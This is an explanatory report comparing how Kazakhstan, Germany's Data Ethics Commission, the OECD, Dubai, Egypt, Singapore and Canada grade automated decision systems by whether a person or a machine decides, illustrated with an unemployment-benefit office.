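# Grading AI applications by who decides, the person or the machine, in national charters and frameworks

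## What does it mean to say that a person or a machine decides?

Some governments regulate artificial intelligence (AI) by grading applications according to how much of a decision people hand over to software. They publish these grades in charters, laws or guidelines. A program that only suggests an answer to an official gets a different grade from one that settles the matter and acts on it. Kazakhstan has three such grades. Other governments sort AI applications by the harm they could do and then name the cases in which a person must decide. Several add a general requirement that a person make the final decision. The National Council for AI's *Egyptian Charter for Responsible AI* (2023), for instance, includes the sentence "Final Human Determination is always in place".

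Grading AI applications by who decides works only if someone can tell who decided, and that is often unclear. Software may determine a refusal that an official later signs, or it may only send a payment that an official chose. Saying that a machine "decides" a case means only that its output settles the outcome and that no person chooses between that outcome and another. The machine need not deliberate as a caseworker might.

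### From information to action

Suppose a woman loses her job and claims unemployment benefit. A person or a program first gathers her wage records and proof of identity. The next step is a recommendation, for example that the agency grant the claim. The decision is the choice to grant or refuse it. Implementation is carrying out the decision, which here means paying her.

Engineers who study automation divide the work in a similar way. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) separated four classes of function that a machine can take over: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and action, and implementing the action. A designer can automate each to a different degree. For grading, it helps to adjust this list by merging analysis with information gathering and separating recommendation from decision, because most of the disputes are about the difference between advice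 and choice.

Engineers have long distinguished between computers that advise and computers that control. Sheridan (1984), in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, described a decision aid as something that answers questions and gives advice while a human operates the controls. Medical diagnosis was among the early uses. In supervisory control, by contrast, a computer stands between the operator and the process and runs part of the process directly. Sheridan compared the decision aid to a research staff in a human organisation, and the controlling computer to a command staff.

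In its work on classification, the OECD (2021), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, used a 2019 definition of an AI system that covers both. The definition lists "recommendations, predictions or decisions" as possible outputs and allows for varying levels of autonomy. A prediction can become a decision without any change to the software. If a program gives the woman's claim an 80% chance of being fraudulent and a caseworker reads the figure, the program has supplied information. If the agency refuses every claim that scores above 75%, the same figure determines the outcome. A manager chose that threshold as a policy, but no one decided her particular claim.

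### Who decides and who implements

The remaining questions about any application are who decides and who implements. The answer to each is either the person or the machine, so there are four combinations. The resulting grid is an analytical tool built from the vocabulary of automation research. It is not a national classification, and Egypt's charter has nothing like it.

In the oldest arrangement, people both make the decision and carry it out. For example, a caseworker reads a woman's file, grants her claim and keys in the payment. Software may have fetched the wage records and even recommended granting the claim, but the caseworker still decides as long as they could have refused it.

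If a caseworker presses "approve" and the payment system does the rest, a person decides and a machine implements the decision. Money may then reach the claimant every month without anyone looking at her file again, and the office may seem highly automated, but the software makes no part of the decision.

A machine both decides and implements the decision when, for example, a program handles a claim without a caseworker opening the file. The program checks the claimant's records against a set of rules or a statistical model, grants or refuses the claim, and then starts the payment or sends the refusal.

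In the last combination, a machine decides and a person carries out the decision. For example, the program marks a claim "refused", and a clerk has to close the file, then type and sign the letter, with no authority to do anything else. An agency could end up with this arrangement because its old payment system has no link to the new software, or because its rules require an official's signature. The claimant cannot tell it apart from the all-human arrangement, since a person writes to her in both cases. The difference is that here the clerk could not have granted the claim. If the clerk could have, the program would only have made a recommendation.

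In real offices, the distinction between a person deciding and a machine deciding is less clear. A clerk may have the authority to depart from the program's answer but never use it, through lack of time or automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows that it is wrong. The grid shows only where authority lies, so evidence is needed to establish how people use it.

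### In, on and out of the loop

Policy writers often prefer another set of terms, based on when a person can intervene. A human is *in the loop* when no outcome takes effect until a person has chosen or approved it. A human is *on the loop* when the machine decides and acts while a person watches and can step in; Singapore calls this "over the loop". A human is *out of the loop* when the machine decides and acts and no person can step in before the outcome takes effect.

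In the benefit office, a caseworker who must approve each claim is in the loop. A supervisor who watches a queue of outgoing refusals, and can halt any of them, is on the loop. If the program sends its refusals overnight and staff find out in the morning, they are out of the loop. A right of appeal does not put a person back in the loop for the original decision. Even if an official reverses the woman's refusal a month later, she has gone a month without the money.

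These terms only partly fit the grid, because they leave out who implements the decision. The clerk who must type the program's refusal carries out the decision but is out of the loop, because the clerk has no authority to change the result.

### Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels

The best-known scale of automation comes from research on underwater robots. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed how people remotely control undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms, and proposed ten levels running from manual work to full automation. A later book, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, explains that the scale was a response to the view at the time that systems were either automated or not, and that the two engineers never intended the levels as guidance for design.

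The descriptions below paraphrase a later version of the scale, which *Ways of Applying Artificial Intelligence in Software Engineering* (Feldt, de Oliveira Neto and Torkar, 2018) adapted for software companies. The other columns apply the grid and the loop terms to the scale.

| Level | What happens | Who decides | Who implements | Human and loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person considers the options, decides and acts | Person | Person | In |
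| 2 | The computer offers options, which the person may ignore | Person | Person (implied) | In |
| 3 | The computer offers a narrower set and the person picks one | Person | Person (implied) | In |
| 4 | The computer also suggests one option, but the person decides and acts | Person | Person | In |
| 5 | The computer suggests an option and carries it out if the person approves | Person | Machine | In |
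| 6 | The computer decides, and the person can veto before it acts | Machine | Machine | On |
| 7 | The computer decides and acts, and must inform the person afterwards | Machine | Machine | Out |
| 8 | As level 7, but the computer informs the person only if asked | Machine | Machine | Out |
| 9 | As level 7, but the program determines whether to inform the person | Machine | Machine | Out |
| 10 | The program also determines whether to decide and act at all | Machine | Machine | Out |

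The machine starts carrying out decisions at level 5 but does not start making them until level 6. These thresholds are easy to confuse. *Do's and Don'ts for Human and Digital Worker Integration* (2020), for example, divides the scale into levels 2 to 4, where machines recommend, and levels 5 to 10, where they execute with less and less oversight. That division is fair for execution, but using it to mark where machines start to decide would misclassify level 5, where nothing happens without a person's approval.

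Levels 5 and 6 differ in what happens if the person does nothing. If the caseworker falls ill, the woman's claim waits at level 5, but at level 6 it is refused when the veto period ends. A veto period long enough for someone to read the file gives a person real power over the outcome. If it lasts ten seconds, the human is only nominally on the loop, but the scale has no separate level for this case.

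Level 7 is less clear-cut than it appears in the table. Staff who learn the next day that a benefit was wrongly granted cannot prevent the first payment, but they can stop the second. Prompt notice therefore comes close to putting a person on the loop when an effect is spread over months, but not when it is one-off.

None of the ten levels describes a machine that decides and a person who implements the decision, because the levels form a single sequence in which the machine takes over acting before it takes over choosing. An office that graded itself by these levels could easily mistake a clerk who carries out a program's decisions for a human decision-maker at level 4.

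Versions of the scale also differ at the bottom. According to *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019), the lowest original level describes a person who does the whole job until the computer carries out the decision. This wording puts level 1 under "person decides, machine implements", which makes sense for an operator on a ship controlling a robot on the seabed. A level number alone is therefore poor wording for a rule.

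Researchers have also objected to the scale on other grounds. *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode* (2024) calls it extremely influential but contentious, partly because it leaves out how people and machines work together. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) calls it "mind-limiting" because a single line makes every gain in automation look like a loss of human control, when a good design might have plenty of both. For example, a benefit system could pay claims automatically and also let staff inspect, freeze and reverse any payment.

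I think most of this criticism leaves the central distinction standing.

 

The number of levels varies with the purpose. *How Much Automation Does a Data Scientist Want?* (2021) has five, the last being a system that decides and executes everything while the "human is not in the loop". *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025) applied the ten levels to software that helps people explore data and found only five of them. *Toward a Human-AI Task Tensor* (Doshi and Moore, 2025) has twenty, but they still rest on a simple division in which either the person or the AI holds the right to decide and the other contributes. For a regulator, the point at which that right passes from one to the other matters more than the number of levels on either side.

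### Autonomy is not risk

An autonomy grade classifies an AI application by how much it decides or acts without a person, while a risk tier classifies it by the harm it could do, whoever decides. An application can have a high autonomy grade and a low risk tier, or the reverse.

A spam filter moves junk messages out of sight without anyone approving each choice, so its autonomy grade is high. A mistake usually means a missed newsletter, so its risk tier is low. *AI Ethics and Governance in Practice* (Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, 2023), a workbook for British civil servants, includes an example of software that identifies people suitable for rehabilitation, to inform a court's choice between rehabilitation and custody. The judge decides, so the software's autonomy grade is low, but a bad recommendation that the judge follows can put someone in prison.

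Another example from the same workbook is harder to grade. Some systems sort immigration applications into low, medium or high risk of fraud, and the category helps determine how much human oversight each application gets. An official may still decide every case, but the software influences which cases the official examines closely. An autonomy grade based only on the final choice would not reflect that influence.

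The two measures are still connected. Feldt and colleagues argue that risk rises with the level of automation, because people have less time to reverse a bad decision. They also argue that risk depends on where a company applies the AI. In their view, software that changes a running product is riskier than software that helps plan its tests. On this view, autonomy adds to the danger already in the setting, and it adds little in a harmless one.

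*The Switch, the Ladder, and the Matrix* (Mökander, Sheth and colleagues, 2023) reviews ways of classifying AI systems for governance. It calls a scheme that ranks systems by risk a "Ladder" and one that considers several aspects at once a "Matrix". A government that used autonomy grades and risk tiers together would have a Matrix. The autonomy grades may be harder to apply than the risk tiers. *Classifying AI Systems*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports a test in which people used several frameworks to classify systems. They judged a system's impact consistently and accurately but struggled with its level of autonomy, and did better when the framework described the autonomy levels more fully.

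### What each kind of document can compel

A grade has practical force only if someone must act on it, which depends on the kind of document it appears in. Mökander and colleagues distinguish hard governance, which imposes legally binding obligations, from soft governance, which allows flexibility.

A charter is a public statement of principles. It compels nobody on its own, though citizens and journalists can hold a government to it. A guideline gives more practical advice on how to meet principles or laws, and ignoring it normally carries no penalty in itself. A government directive is an order from a central authority that officials in its own departments must follow. It affects private companies only indirectly, for example through the terms of a public contract. (In European Union law, a "directive" is a law that requires member states to pass laws of their own.) A statute is a law passed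 by a legislature. It can bind companies as well as officials, and courts can enforce it.

A document's title and wording can both mislead readers about its legal force. Egypt's National Council for AI described its charter as a "soft launch", yet the text repeatedly uses the word "must". Government AI projects must begin with an impact assessment, and foreign companies must adhere to the guidelines. A policy tracker, Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Egyptian Charter for Responsible Artificial Intelligence, including design requirements*, uses the verb "mandates" in its summary of the charter. But Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025), a legal guide, found that the council had issued no official AI-specific regulations, which left Egypt relying on ethical guidelines and existing laws. The *Egypt National Guidelines for Trustworthy and Responsible AI* (2026) offer a national reference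 for both the public and the private sector, but that wide audience does not give them legal force, and fining a company would still require a basis in law.

Non-binding documents can have some force inside a government. Under Egypt's charter, the communications ministry should commission and supervise government AI projects to ensure compliance, so a department that ignored the charter could face objections from the ministry. A private firm would be at more risk from the consumer-protection, data-protection and cybercrime laws that the charter mentions than from the charter itself.

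## Which national documents grade AI by who decides, and where do they draw the lines?

Kazakhstan distinguishes between human and machine decisions by statute. Article 17(2) of its law *On Artificial Intelligence* (2025) divides AI systems into three grades of autonomy. The president signed the law in November 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It binds private owners and users of AI systems as well as state bodies.

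### Kazakhstan's three grades

A *low-autonomy* system processes data and produces recommendations, forecasts or options, while a person always makes the final choice and acts on it. A *medium-autonomy* system makes decisions itself, but a person can still correct or cancel them. A *high-autonomy* system also makes decisions itself, but correction or cancellation by a person is "completely excluded or technically impossible" (unofficial English translation).

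The boundary between low and medium autonomy depends on who chooses, and the one between medium and high depends on whether anyone can reverse the choice. Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale has no boundary based on reversibility, so staff might easily undo a decision made even at level 10.

In the benefit office, a caseworker who reads a recommendation, grants the claim and enters the payment is using a low-autonomy system. The caseworker both makes the decision and implements it. If the program itself grants or refuses claims and a supervisor can change the result, the system has medium autonomy. It has high autonomy only if nobody can change the result. The machine decides in both cases, so medium and high autonomy fall in the same half of the decide/implement grid. Neither definition specifies who implements the decision, so a program that sends its own refusals can have the same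 grade as one whose refusals a clerk must type up.

None of the three definitions neatly fits a common arrangement in which a caseworker presses "approve" and the payment system does the rest. Read literally, low autonomy requires the person to both make the choice and take the action, and here the person only makes the choice. The Russian text also requires both. The system does not have medium autonomy either, because the software decides nothing. It is sensible to count the click as the person's action and call the system low-autonomy, because otherwise much payment software would have no grade. This is an interpretation, because the wording does not settle the question.

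Article 1(6) of the same law offers more exact terms, listing information, decisions and actions as separate results that an AI system can produce. Grades based on that list could have distinguished between software that informs, software that decides, and software that only acts on a person's decision.

### Corrections that come too late

The definition of medium autonomy sets no deadline for correcting a decision. Suppose a power company's program cuts off a house because it has classed the account as abandoned. A manager can cancel the decision the next morning, but someone in the house who relied on an electric breathing machine may have died overnight. On a literal reading, the system still has medium autonomy because a person could cancel its decision. A program that waits a week for objections before cutting anyone off would get the same grade.

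"Cancellation" could be read more strictly, to mean undoing the effects as well as the decision. The power company's program would then have high autonomy, but so would much routine software, because most wrong decisions have some effect that cannot be undone. For instance, paying a benefit late does not undo the month the recipient spent without it.

The definition also leaves open who must be able to make the correction. It could be the caseworker, a supervisor or an official in another city. If it could also be a judge who annuls a refusal a year later, hardly any official decision could come from a high-autonomy system. The grade would then apply mainly to acts that nobody can reverse, such as the launch of an interceptor missile or an irrevocable transfer of money. A narrower reading would count only people inside the organisation that runs the system.

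Because of these gaps, an organisation could move a system from high to medium autonomy by adding a correction procedure that nobody uses. The medium grade requires only that correction remain possible, so a system can qualify without anyone looking at a case.

The low grade has a similar weakness. All three definitions depend on a system's intended use, so a program meant to give recommendations keeps its low grade even in an office where caseworkers approve every recommendation without reading it. The word "always" in the definition requires a human choice in each case but sets no standard for how carefully the person makes it.

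Article 17(2) introduces the grades as measures of independence in decision-making and "impact on the user", but none of the three definitions mentions impact. Under the law's general definition, a user is a person who uses the system to perform a function or task. In the benefit office that is normally the caseworker, although the effect on the claimant matters most.

### What follows from a Kazakh grade

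Article 17(2) leaves the special rules for creating and operating high-autonomy systems to other laws of Kazakhstan. It attaches no particular duty to low or medium autonomy and does not specify who assigns the grades.

Most of the law's duties apply whatever a system's autonomy grade. For example, owners must manage risks and keep documentation that varies with a system's effect on safety, rights and public order. A separate paragraph, Article 17(1), sorts systems into minimal, medium and high risk. As adopted in 2025, it bases the risk level on what could happen if a system malfunctioned or stopped working. That test suits a power grid better than a benefit program, which can do the most harm while running as its owner intended. An amending law of 24 June 2026 revises the risk paragraph but, according to the editorial notes in the official text, not the autonomy paragraph.

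The high grade, which covers systems whose decisions nobody can correct, also seems to conflict with two of the law's general principles. Article 8 obliges owners and users to keep continuous control over an AI system, each according to their role. Article 9 requires that the operation of AI preserve people's free will in making decisions. Kazakhstan could reconcile these provisions by distinguishing control over a system from control over each decision, though the law does not spell this out. An operator may be able to switch off a machine without being able to reverse what it has already done.

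### Germany's middle category

Six years before Kazakhstan's law, a German advisory body had tried to deal with the caseworker who decides only on paper. The federal government set up the Data Ethics Commission in July 2018 and gave it a year to propose rules for data and algorithms. In its opinion of October 2019, the Data Ethics Commission (2019) distinguished three levels of algorithmic involvement in human decision-making:

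- *Algorithm-based* decisions are human decisions that rest wholly or partly on information from algorithmic calculations.
- *Algorithm-driven* decisions are also human decisions, but the software's output shapes them so strongly that it restricts the person's real ability to decide.
- *Algorithm-determined* decisions trigger consequences automatically, and the procedure does not provide for a human decision in the individual case.

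Under the German categories, a caseworker who consults a fraud score along with a woman's wage records and her own account makes an algorithm-based decision. If the caseworker has three minutes per file, sees only the score and must justify every departure from it to a manager, the decision is probably algorithm-driven. The decide/implement grid puts both cases in the same place because a person has the authority to decide in each, and both caseworkers could be using a low-autonomy system under Kazakhstan's law.

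The original German definition of an algorithm-driven decision is a little clearer than the English summary about what the software restricts. The German Institute for Human Rights quotes it in *Algorithmische Entscheidungssysteme*, and it refers to the person's "tatsächlicher Entscheidungsspielraum", or actual room for decision. A person's formal authority to decide is therefore not enough to keep a decision in the algorithm-based category.

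This makes the middle category realistic but hard to apply. The commission's summary gives no threshold for how much the software must restrict a person's choice before a decision falls into it, such as a minimum time per case or a rate at which staff depart from the software's advice. The levels also depend on how people and machines share tasks in the specific case, so the same program could support algorithm-based decisions in a well-staffed office and algorithm-driven ones in an overworked office. A supplier therefore could not label the program with a category in advance, and an agency could change category by cutting its staff.

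The definition of an algorithm-determined decision also leaves a gap, because it requires both that the consequences follow automatically and that no human decision is planned. When a clerk must type in a program's refusal of a claim, no person decides the claim, but the refusal doesn't take effect until the clerk enters it. This case is closest to an algorithm-determined decision, since the clerk only types in the result.

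Reversibility marks the upper boundary in Kazakhstan, but in Germany it is part of a separate assessment of harm, not of the definitions. The Data Ethics Commission proposed five levels of "criticality", from systems that need no special measures to systems that the state should ban. The factors that set a system's level include the algorithm's role in the decision, the reversibility of the effects, the rights at stake and the number of people affected, so classing a decision as algorithm-driven does not by itself determine its legal consequences.

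The Data Ethics Commission was wary of relying too heavily on its own distinctions. It recommended additional safeguards for algorithm-based and algorithm-driven systems because it thought their influence in practice "may be almost as significant" as that of algorithm-determined ones. It also thought people should be able to get meaningful information about a system's logic whenever profiling is involved, even if a person later makes the decision. None of this had legal force, since the commission could only make recommendations to the government.

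### The OECD's test of who acts

The OECD (2022) drew its lines in another place again. Its framework for classifying AI systems is a voluntary tool for policymakers, and autonomy is one criterion among several dozen. The framework starts from the moment when someone or something acts on a model's output. It calls whoever or whatever does so an "actuator", which can be a person or a machine. The autonomy grade depends on how that action comes about, and there are four levels, adapted from research in aviation:

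- With *no action autonomy*, the system cannot act on its output, which a person may use or disregard at will.
- With *low action autonomy*, the system acts if a person agrees.
- With *medium action autonomy*, the system acts unless a person vetoes the action.
- With *high action autonomy*, the system acts without human involvement.

These levels compress Sheridan and Verplank's scale. Levels 1 to 4 of that scale correspond roughly to no action autonomy, level 5 to low, level 6 to medium and levels 7 to 10 to high. The approve button, which is hard to classify in Kazakhstan's system, clearly belongs under low action autonomy.

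The OECD and Kazakhstan use similar terms to grade AI autonomy but draw the lines in different places, so "medium autonomy" means different things in the two systems. A program that only advises has low autonomy under Kazakhstan's system but no action autonomy under the OECD's. A program that refuses claims overnight, when staff can reverse the refusals in the morning, has medium autonomy under Kazakhstan's system and high action autonomy under the OECD's.

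The table applies the definitions to five arrangements in the benefit office.

| Arrangement | Kazakhstan | Germany | OECD |
|---|---|---|---|
| A caseworker reads a recommendation, decides and keys in the payment | Low | Algorithm-based, or algorithm-driven if the caseworker has little real choice | None |
| A caseworker approves the claim and the system pays | Probably low | Algorithm-based or algorithm-driven, as above | Low |
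| The program refuses the claim unless a supervisor vetoes the refusal in time | Medium | Probably algorithm-determined | Medium |
| The program refuses the claim overnight and staff can reverse the refusal later | Medium | Algorithm-determined | High |
| The program refuses the claim and a clerk must type the letter | Medium if someone else can reverse the refusal, otherwise high | Closest to algorithm-determined | No level fits |

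The OECD's levels don't fit the last arrangement because they measure who acts and only assume who decides. The program cannot send the letter, which suggests the level of no action autonomy. But that level also assumes that the person can disregard the output, which the clerk cannot do.

The OECD tested the framework in a 2021 public survey, in which 151 people each classified one of seven systems. On a system's autonomy, an average of 56% of respondents gave the same answer. There were three possible answers, so the most popular had to get at least a third of responses. On risks to human rights and democratic values, which also had three possible answers, average agreement was 70%. In CSET's test, people also judged impact more reliably than autonomy. The OECD's published autonomy criterion has four levels, so the survey does not measure exactly how well people can apply the final wording.

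The systems that divided respondents suggest why the question is hard. Fifty-one people classified an online shop's recommendation engine, and they disagreed. The engine chooses which products to display without asking anyone, but the shopper chooses what to buy, so its autonomy is high or low depending on which choice the respondent considered. Another system finds icebergs in satellite images and enters their positions in a marine safety database. Some respondents may have seen the entry as an action and others as information for sailors. People mostly agreed, however, about AlphaGo Zero, a program that makes its own moves in the board game Go.

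Agreement was also low on a credit-scoring system, a case much closer to the benefit office. No more than half of the 26 respondents chose the same answer about its autonomy. The OECD's own experts gave it low autonomy, which under the published definitions means the system acts on its score once a person agrees. The same software has no action autonomy if a bank employee reads the score and then processes the loan by hand, and high action autonomy if the bank issues or refuses loans automatically. A grade for "a credit-scoring system" therefore means little without a description of what happens after the score appears.

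The framework attaches no duties to any level, but it identifies high action autonomy as a matter for policymakers, particularly in critical functions or where human rights are at risk.

### Dubai's icons for research and content

The *Framework for Research and Publications Standards for Human-Machine Collaboration*, published in July 2025 by the Dubai Future Foundation, a government foundation, introduced a set of icons that show readers how far machines shaped a piece of research or content. Its scale looks more detailed than the other scales, but it does not grade decisions about people. It would cover an annual report on unemployment benefit, but not the program that refuses the woman's claim.

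There are five levels:

| Icon | Human role | Machine role |
|---|---|---|
| All human | Does all the work | None |
| Human led | Leads | Checks, corrects and enhances |
| Machine assisted | Collaborates | Collaborates |
| Machine led | Checks, corrects and enhances | Leads |
| All machine | None | Does all the work |

Authors pair these icons with nine functions: ideation, literature review, data collection, data analysis, data interpretation, writing, translation, visuals, and design. For example, a report's writing might be human led and its translation all machine. The foundation rejected using the five levels alone because a single label for a mixed process could understate people's contribution or mislead readers about the machine's. It also rejected percentages as subjective and hard to standardise.

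Most grades on the scale depend on who initiated and led the work. The Dubai Future Foundation's *Icons for human–machine collaboration*, a guidance page, says "machine assisted" is less clear-cut because it describes people and machines passing work back and forth until the result is good enough. The page suggests classifying an image by how it began, as human led if it started from a person's concept and original artwork, or as machine assisted if it involved AI tools from the start.

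The icons show who did the work, but not who decides whether to publish it, because publication is not one of the nine functions. An editor may have the power to reject a machine-led article without having changed a word of it, and a website might automatically publish an article that a person wrote alone. The icons are only loosely related to the in, on and out of the loop terms, which describe when a person can intervene, although the guidance page describes the two as "closely related".

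The icons are voluntary for most people but mandatory for Dubai Government entities and those working with the Dubai Government, although the Dubai Future Foundation still labels them a beta version. The foundation warns that "Disclosure is not a disclaimer" and holds authors who use the icons fully responsible for their work, including any errors.

Pairing levels with functions would also be useful outside publishing. A benefit agency could report separately who gathers the evidence, who recommends, who decides and who issues the payment, much as Parasuraman and colleagues proposed for automation in general. That would identify the clerk who only types letters, who is hard to place in any scheme that gives the whole application one grade.

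### Egypt's charter and strategies

Egypt's charter does not grade AI applications by who decides. Digital Policy Alert dates its adoption to 19 April 2023 and notes its emphasis on human oversight. A general requirement that a human make the final decision does not sort applications into grades or separate the person who makes a decision from the person or machine that carries it out.

Egypt's strategies are about adopting AI and building an industry, and they discuss decisions in broad terms. The National Council for Artificial Intelligence's *National AI Strategy* (2021) set out to automate government processes and to embed AI "into the decision-making cycle". That aim could cover both a program that drafts advice for a minister and one that refuses benefits without human involvement. The strategy also adopts the OECD's definition of AI, which mentions levels of autonomy without defining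 them.

Egypt's second strategy, for 2025 to 2030, plans a comprehensive regulatory system and reports that an AI law was in its final stage of development. The system's objectives cover safety, ethics and assurance, but not grading by who decides. The strategy lists decision-support systems among the country's opportunities, as a way "to compensate for technical expertise". Such tools leave the choice with a person, so Kazakhstan would give them low autonomy. But an official who needs the software because expertise is scarce is poorly equipped to disagree with it, so Germany's commission might well have called the resulting decisions algorithm-driven.

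Egypt's more recent guidance also appears to be based more on principles than on grades. The OECD's online policy entry for the National Council for AI's charter describes the country's generative AI guidelines as a "principles-based framework" that covers risks, ethical safeguards and advice for particular sectors.

Kazakhstan's law comes closest of these documents to separating deciding from implementing in binding language. It refers to a person's "final choice and actions", but treats the two together as a condition of low autonomy, not as separate tests. Singapore and Canada also vary the human role, but they base it on the likely harm.

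### The documents compared

| Document | Legal status | Levels | Dividing test | Consequence of each level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republic of Kazakhstan, AI law, Article 17(2) | Statute, in force since January 2026 | Low, medium and high autonomy | Low or medium: whether a person makes the final choice and acts. Medium or high: whether a person can correct or cancel the machine's decision | Low and medium: no duty specific to the grade. High: special rules, left to other laws |
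| Data Ethics Commission, opinion of 2019 | Advisory | Algorithm-based, algorithm-driven and algorithm-determined decisions | Whether the procedure provides for a human decision in each case and, if so, whether the software restricts the person's real choice | No fixed duty at any level. The algorithm's role counts towards a separate scale of harm. The commission proposed extra safeguards for algorithm-based and algorithm-driven systems |
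| OECD, classification framework of 2022 | Voluntary tool | No, low, medium and high action autonomy | Whether the system can act on its output and, if so, whether it needs consent, is open to a veto or acts without human involvement | No duty at any level. High: flagged for policymakers' attention |
| Dubai Future Foundation, icons of 2025 | Mandatory for Dubai Government entities and those working with the Dubai Government; otherwise voluntary | All human, human led, machine assisted, machine led and all machine | Who initiated and led each function in making research or content | Every level: authors who use the system display the matching icon and remain fully responsible |
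| National Council for AI, Egyptian charter of 2023 | Non-binding charter | None | None | None; final human determination is a general requirement |

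## How do risk-based frameworks settle which decisions need a person?

Risk-based frameworks start from the harm a wrong outcome could cause, whereas Kazakhstan's autonomy grades start from what the machine does. An organisation using a risk-based framework estimates that harm before choosing how much of the decision to give to software. Similar programs may recommend a film and refuse someone unemployment benefit, but only the refusal is likely to need a caseworker.

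The data protection supervisor for the European Union's institutions (EDPS, 2026) recommends this order of reasoning in a checklist on automated decisions. Processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk needs formal, fail-safe oversight, while lighter arrangements may be enough elsewhere. An office still has to turn "high risk" into instructions about who reads which file, and Singapore offers a method for this based on judgement, while Canada offers one based on a score.

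### Singapore's matrix

The *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020), from Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), is voluntary guidance for organisations that deploy AI at scale. An organisation first weighs its reasons for using AI, such as lower costs or more consistent decisions, against the risks. Some risks appear only when many people are affected at once. For example, the whole market may become more volatile if enough investors follow the same stock-picking algorithm.

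The organisation then places the decision on a two-by-two matrix, rating both the probability and the severity of harm to whoever the decision is about as high or low. It uses the result to help choose whether to keep a human in the loop, over the loop or out of the loop. It should document the assessment and repeat it regularly, since both the software and public expectations change.

PDPC does not assign a level of human involvement to each cell of its matrix. Its one worked example is an online shop that wants to recommend food products automatically. A bad recommendation does little harm because the shopper still decides whether to buy, so the shop can leave humans out of the loop even if bad recommendations are common. This reasoning depends on the shopper's choice. Someone whose benefit claim is refused has no such choice, so the same reasoning would not justify leaving the caseworker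 out of that decision.

The cell for severe but unlikely harm is the hardest to interpret. A cautious organisation might want a person to approve every case, while another might think a supervisor who can step in is enough. Computer Weekly reported that DBS, a Singaporean bank, considered the matrix for its anti-money-laundering model and put humans over the loop. Suade Labs, whose software helps financial firms comply with regulation, keeps experts in the loop to interpret the software's results, because mistakes are serious and the work takes specialist knowledge. It keeps humans over the loop for tuning the model, so that it can adjust the balance between false alarms and missed problems for different customers.

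A benefit office could also use the matrix to assign different human roles to a single program's decisions, depending on the outcome. Wrongly refusing a claim may leave someone without rent money, while the cost of wrongly granting one falls mostly on public funds, at least until the office demands repayment. The office might let the program grant routine claims but send every proposed refusal to a caseworker.

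PDPC also lists factors outside the matrix, including whether the harm is physical, whether it is reversible and whether human involvement is practical. Grab, a ride-hailing company, left humans out of the loop because it makes more than 5,000 trip allocations a minute and a poor match usually does little or no harm to life.

The two considerations conflict for driverless cars, which can kill people but which PDPC gives as an example of a system where keeping a human in the loop is impractical. If impracticality were a sufficient reason to leave people out, an organisation could justify full automation by building a system too fast to supervise. PDPC limits this for safety-critical systems by advising that a person be able to take control or, where that is impossible, that the system shut down safely. It also advises organisations to consider alternatives to AI when the cost of using AI ethically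 exceeds the expected benefit.

The definitions are not always easy to apply. PDPC illustrates "human-over-the-loop" with a satellite navigation system that offers several routes. The driver picks one and can change the settings during the trip. But when software offers options and a person chooses and acts, it is at about level 3 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the human is in the loop. The example fits better if the relevant decision is the continuous recalculation of the route, which the driver only monitors.

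### Canada's score

Canada replaces much of this judgement with a scored questionnaire. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* binds most federal departments and covers software that assists or replaces an official's judgement in administrative decisions. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* confirms that the directive applies even when an officer makes the final decision. The government amended both the directive and the questionnaire on 24 June 2025, according to its *Progress on AI in government*.

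The May 2026 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. Questions about data are worth up to 55 of these points and questions about impact up to 52. The remaining points are for questions about the project (22), the system (17), the algorithm (15) and the type of decision (8). Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover mitigation measures such as consultation, data quality, audit trails and privacy protection.

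A department adds up its risk points to get a raw score. If it has at least 80% of the available mitigation points, it deducts 15% from the raw score. The result, as a percentage of the maximum score, determines the impact level.

| Level | Score | Typical effects of the decision | Who decides each case |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or no impact, brief and easily reversible | The system may decide |
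| II | 26–50% | Moderate, short-term and likely reversible | The system may decide |
| III | 51–75% | High, difficult to reverse and possibly ongoing | A person must make the final decision |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high, irreversible and perpetual | A person must make the final decision |

The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), the consultation draft for the 2025 amendment, kept the existing division between Levels II and III and described the human role more fully. At Levels I and II, people take part in quality assurance and can override the system. At Levels III and IV, they review its decisions or recommendations "for accuracy and appropriateness" and make the final decision.

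People have the same role in individual cases at Levels III and IV. The levels differ partly in who approves the system before it goes into use. The deputy head, the most senior official in the department, approves it at Level III, and the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, approves it at Level IV. Approving a system is separate from deciding a case, and a minister who approves a benefit program will never see the woman's claim.

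### A worked score

Suppose a department plans a program to decide unemployment claims. The following scores are invented, but the calculation follows the current rules. The program gets 12 points for the project, 8 for the system, 9 for the algorithm, 6 for the type of decision, 32 for impact and 28 for data. Its raw score is 95 out of 169, or about 56%.

With 61 mitigation points, or 79% of the maximum, the department gets no deduction. The program stays at Level III, so a person must make the final decision on every claim. With 62 points, or 81%, the department deducts 15%, and the score falls to 80.75, or about 48%. The program then drops to Level II and may decide claims without a caseworker.

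One mitigation point can therefore change who decides. Any raw score from 87 to 99 would move from Level III to Level II in the same way. This is partly reasonable because good data and a working appeals process reduce the expected harm, but neither replaces a caseworker who notices that the woman's employer reported the wrong leaving date. A department could earn the deciding point through consultation, which may improve the program's design but will not correct her record.

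The weights also mean that severe impact alone cannot trigger the requirement for a human decision. A system with the maximum score for both impact and type of decision, and no points elsewhere, would have 60 points, or about 36%. That would place it at Level II, even though its effects might be irreversible and fit the description of Level IV. Such a system is unrealistic, since software that decides people's claims almost always uses personal data, which adds points. Missing information can also lower the level, because a department has to choose the lowest-scoring answer when it does not know the answer to a question.

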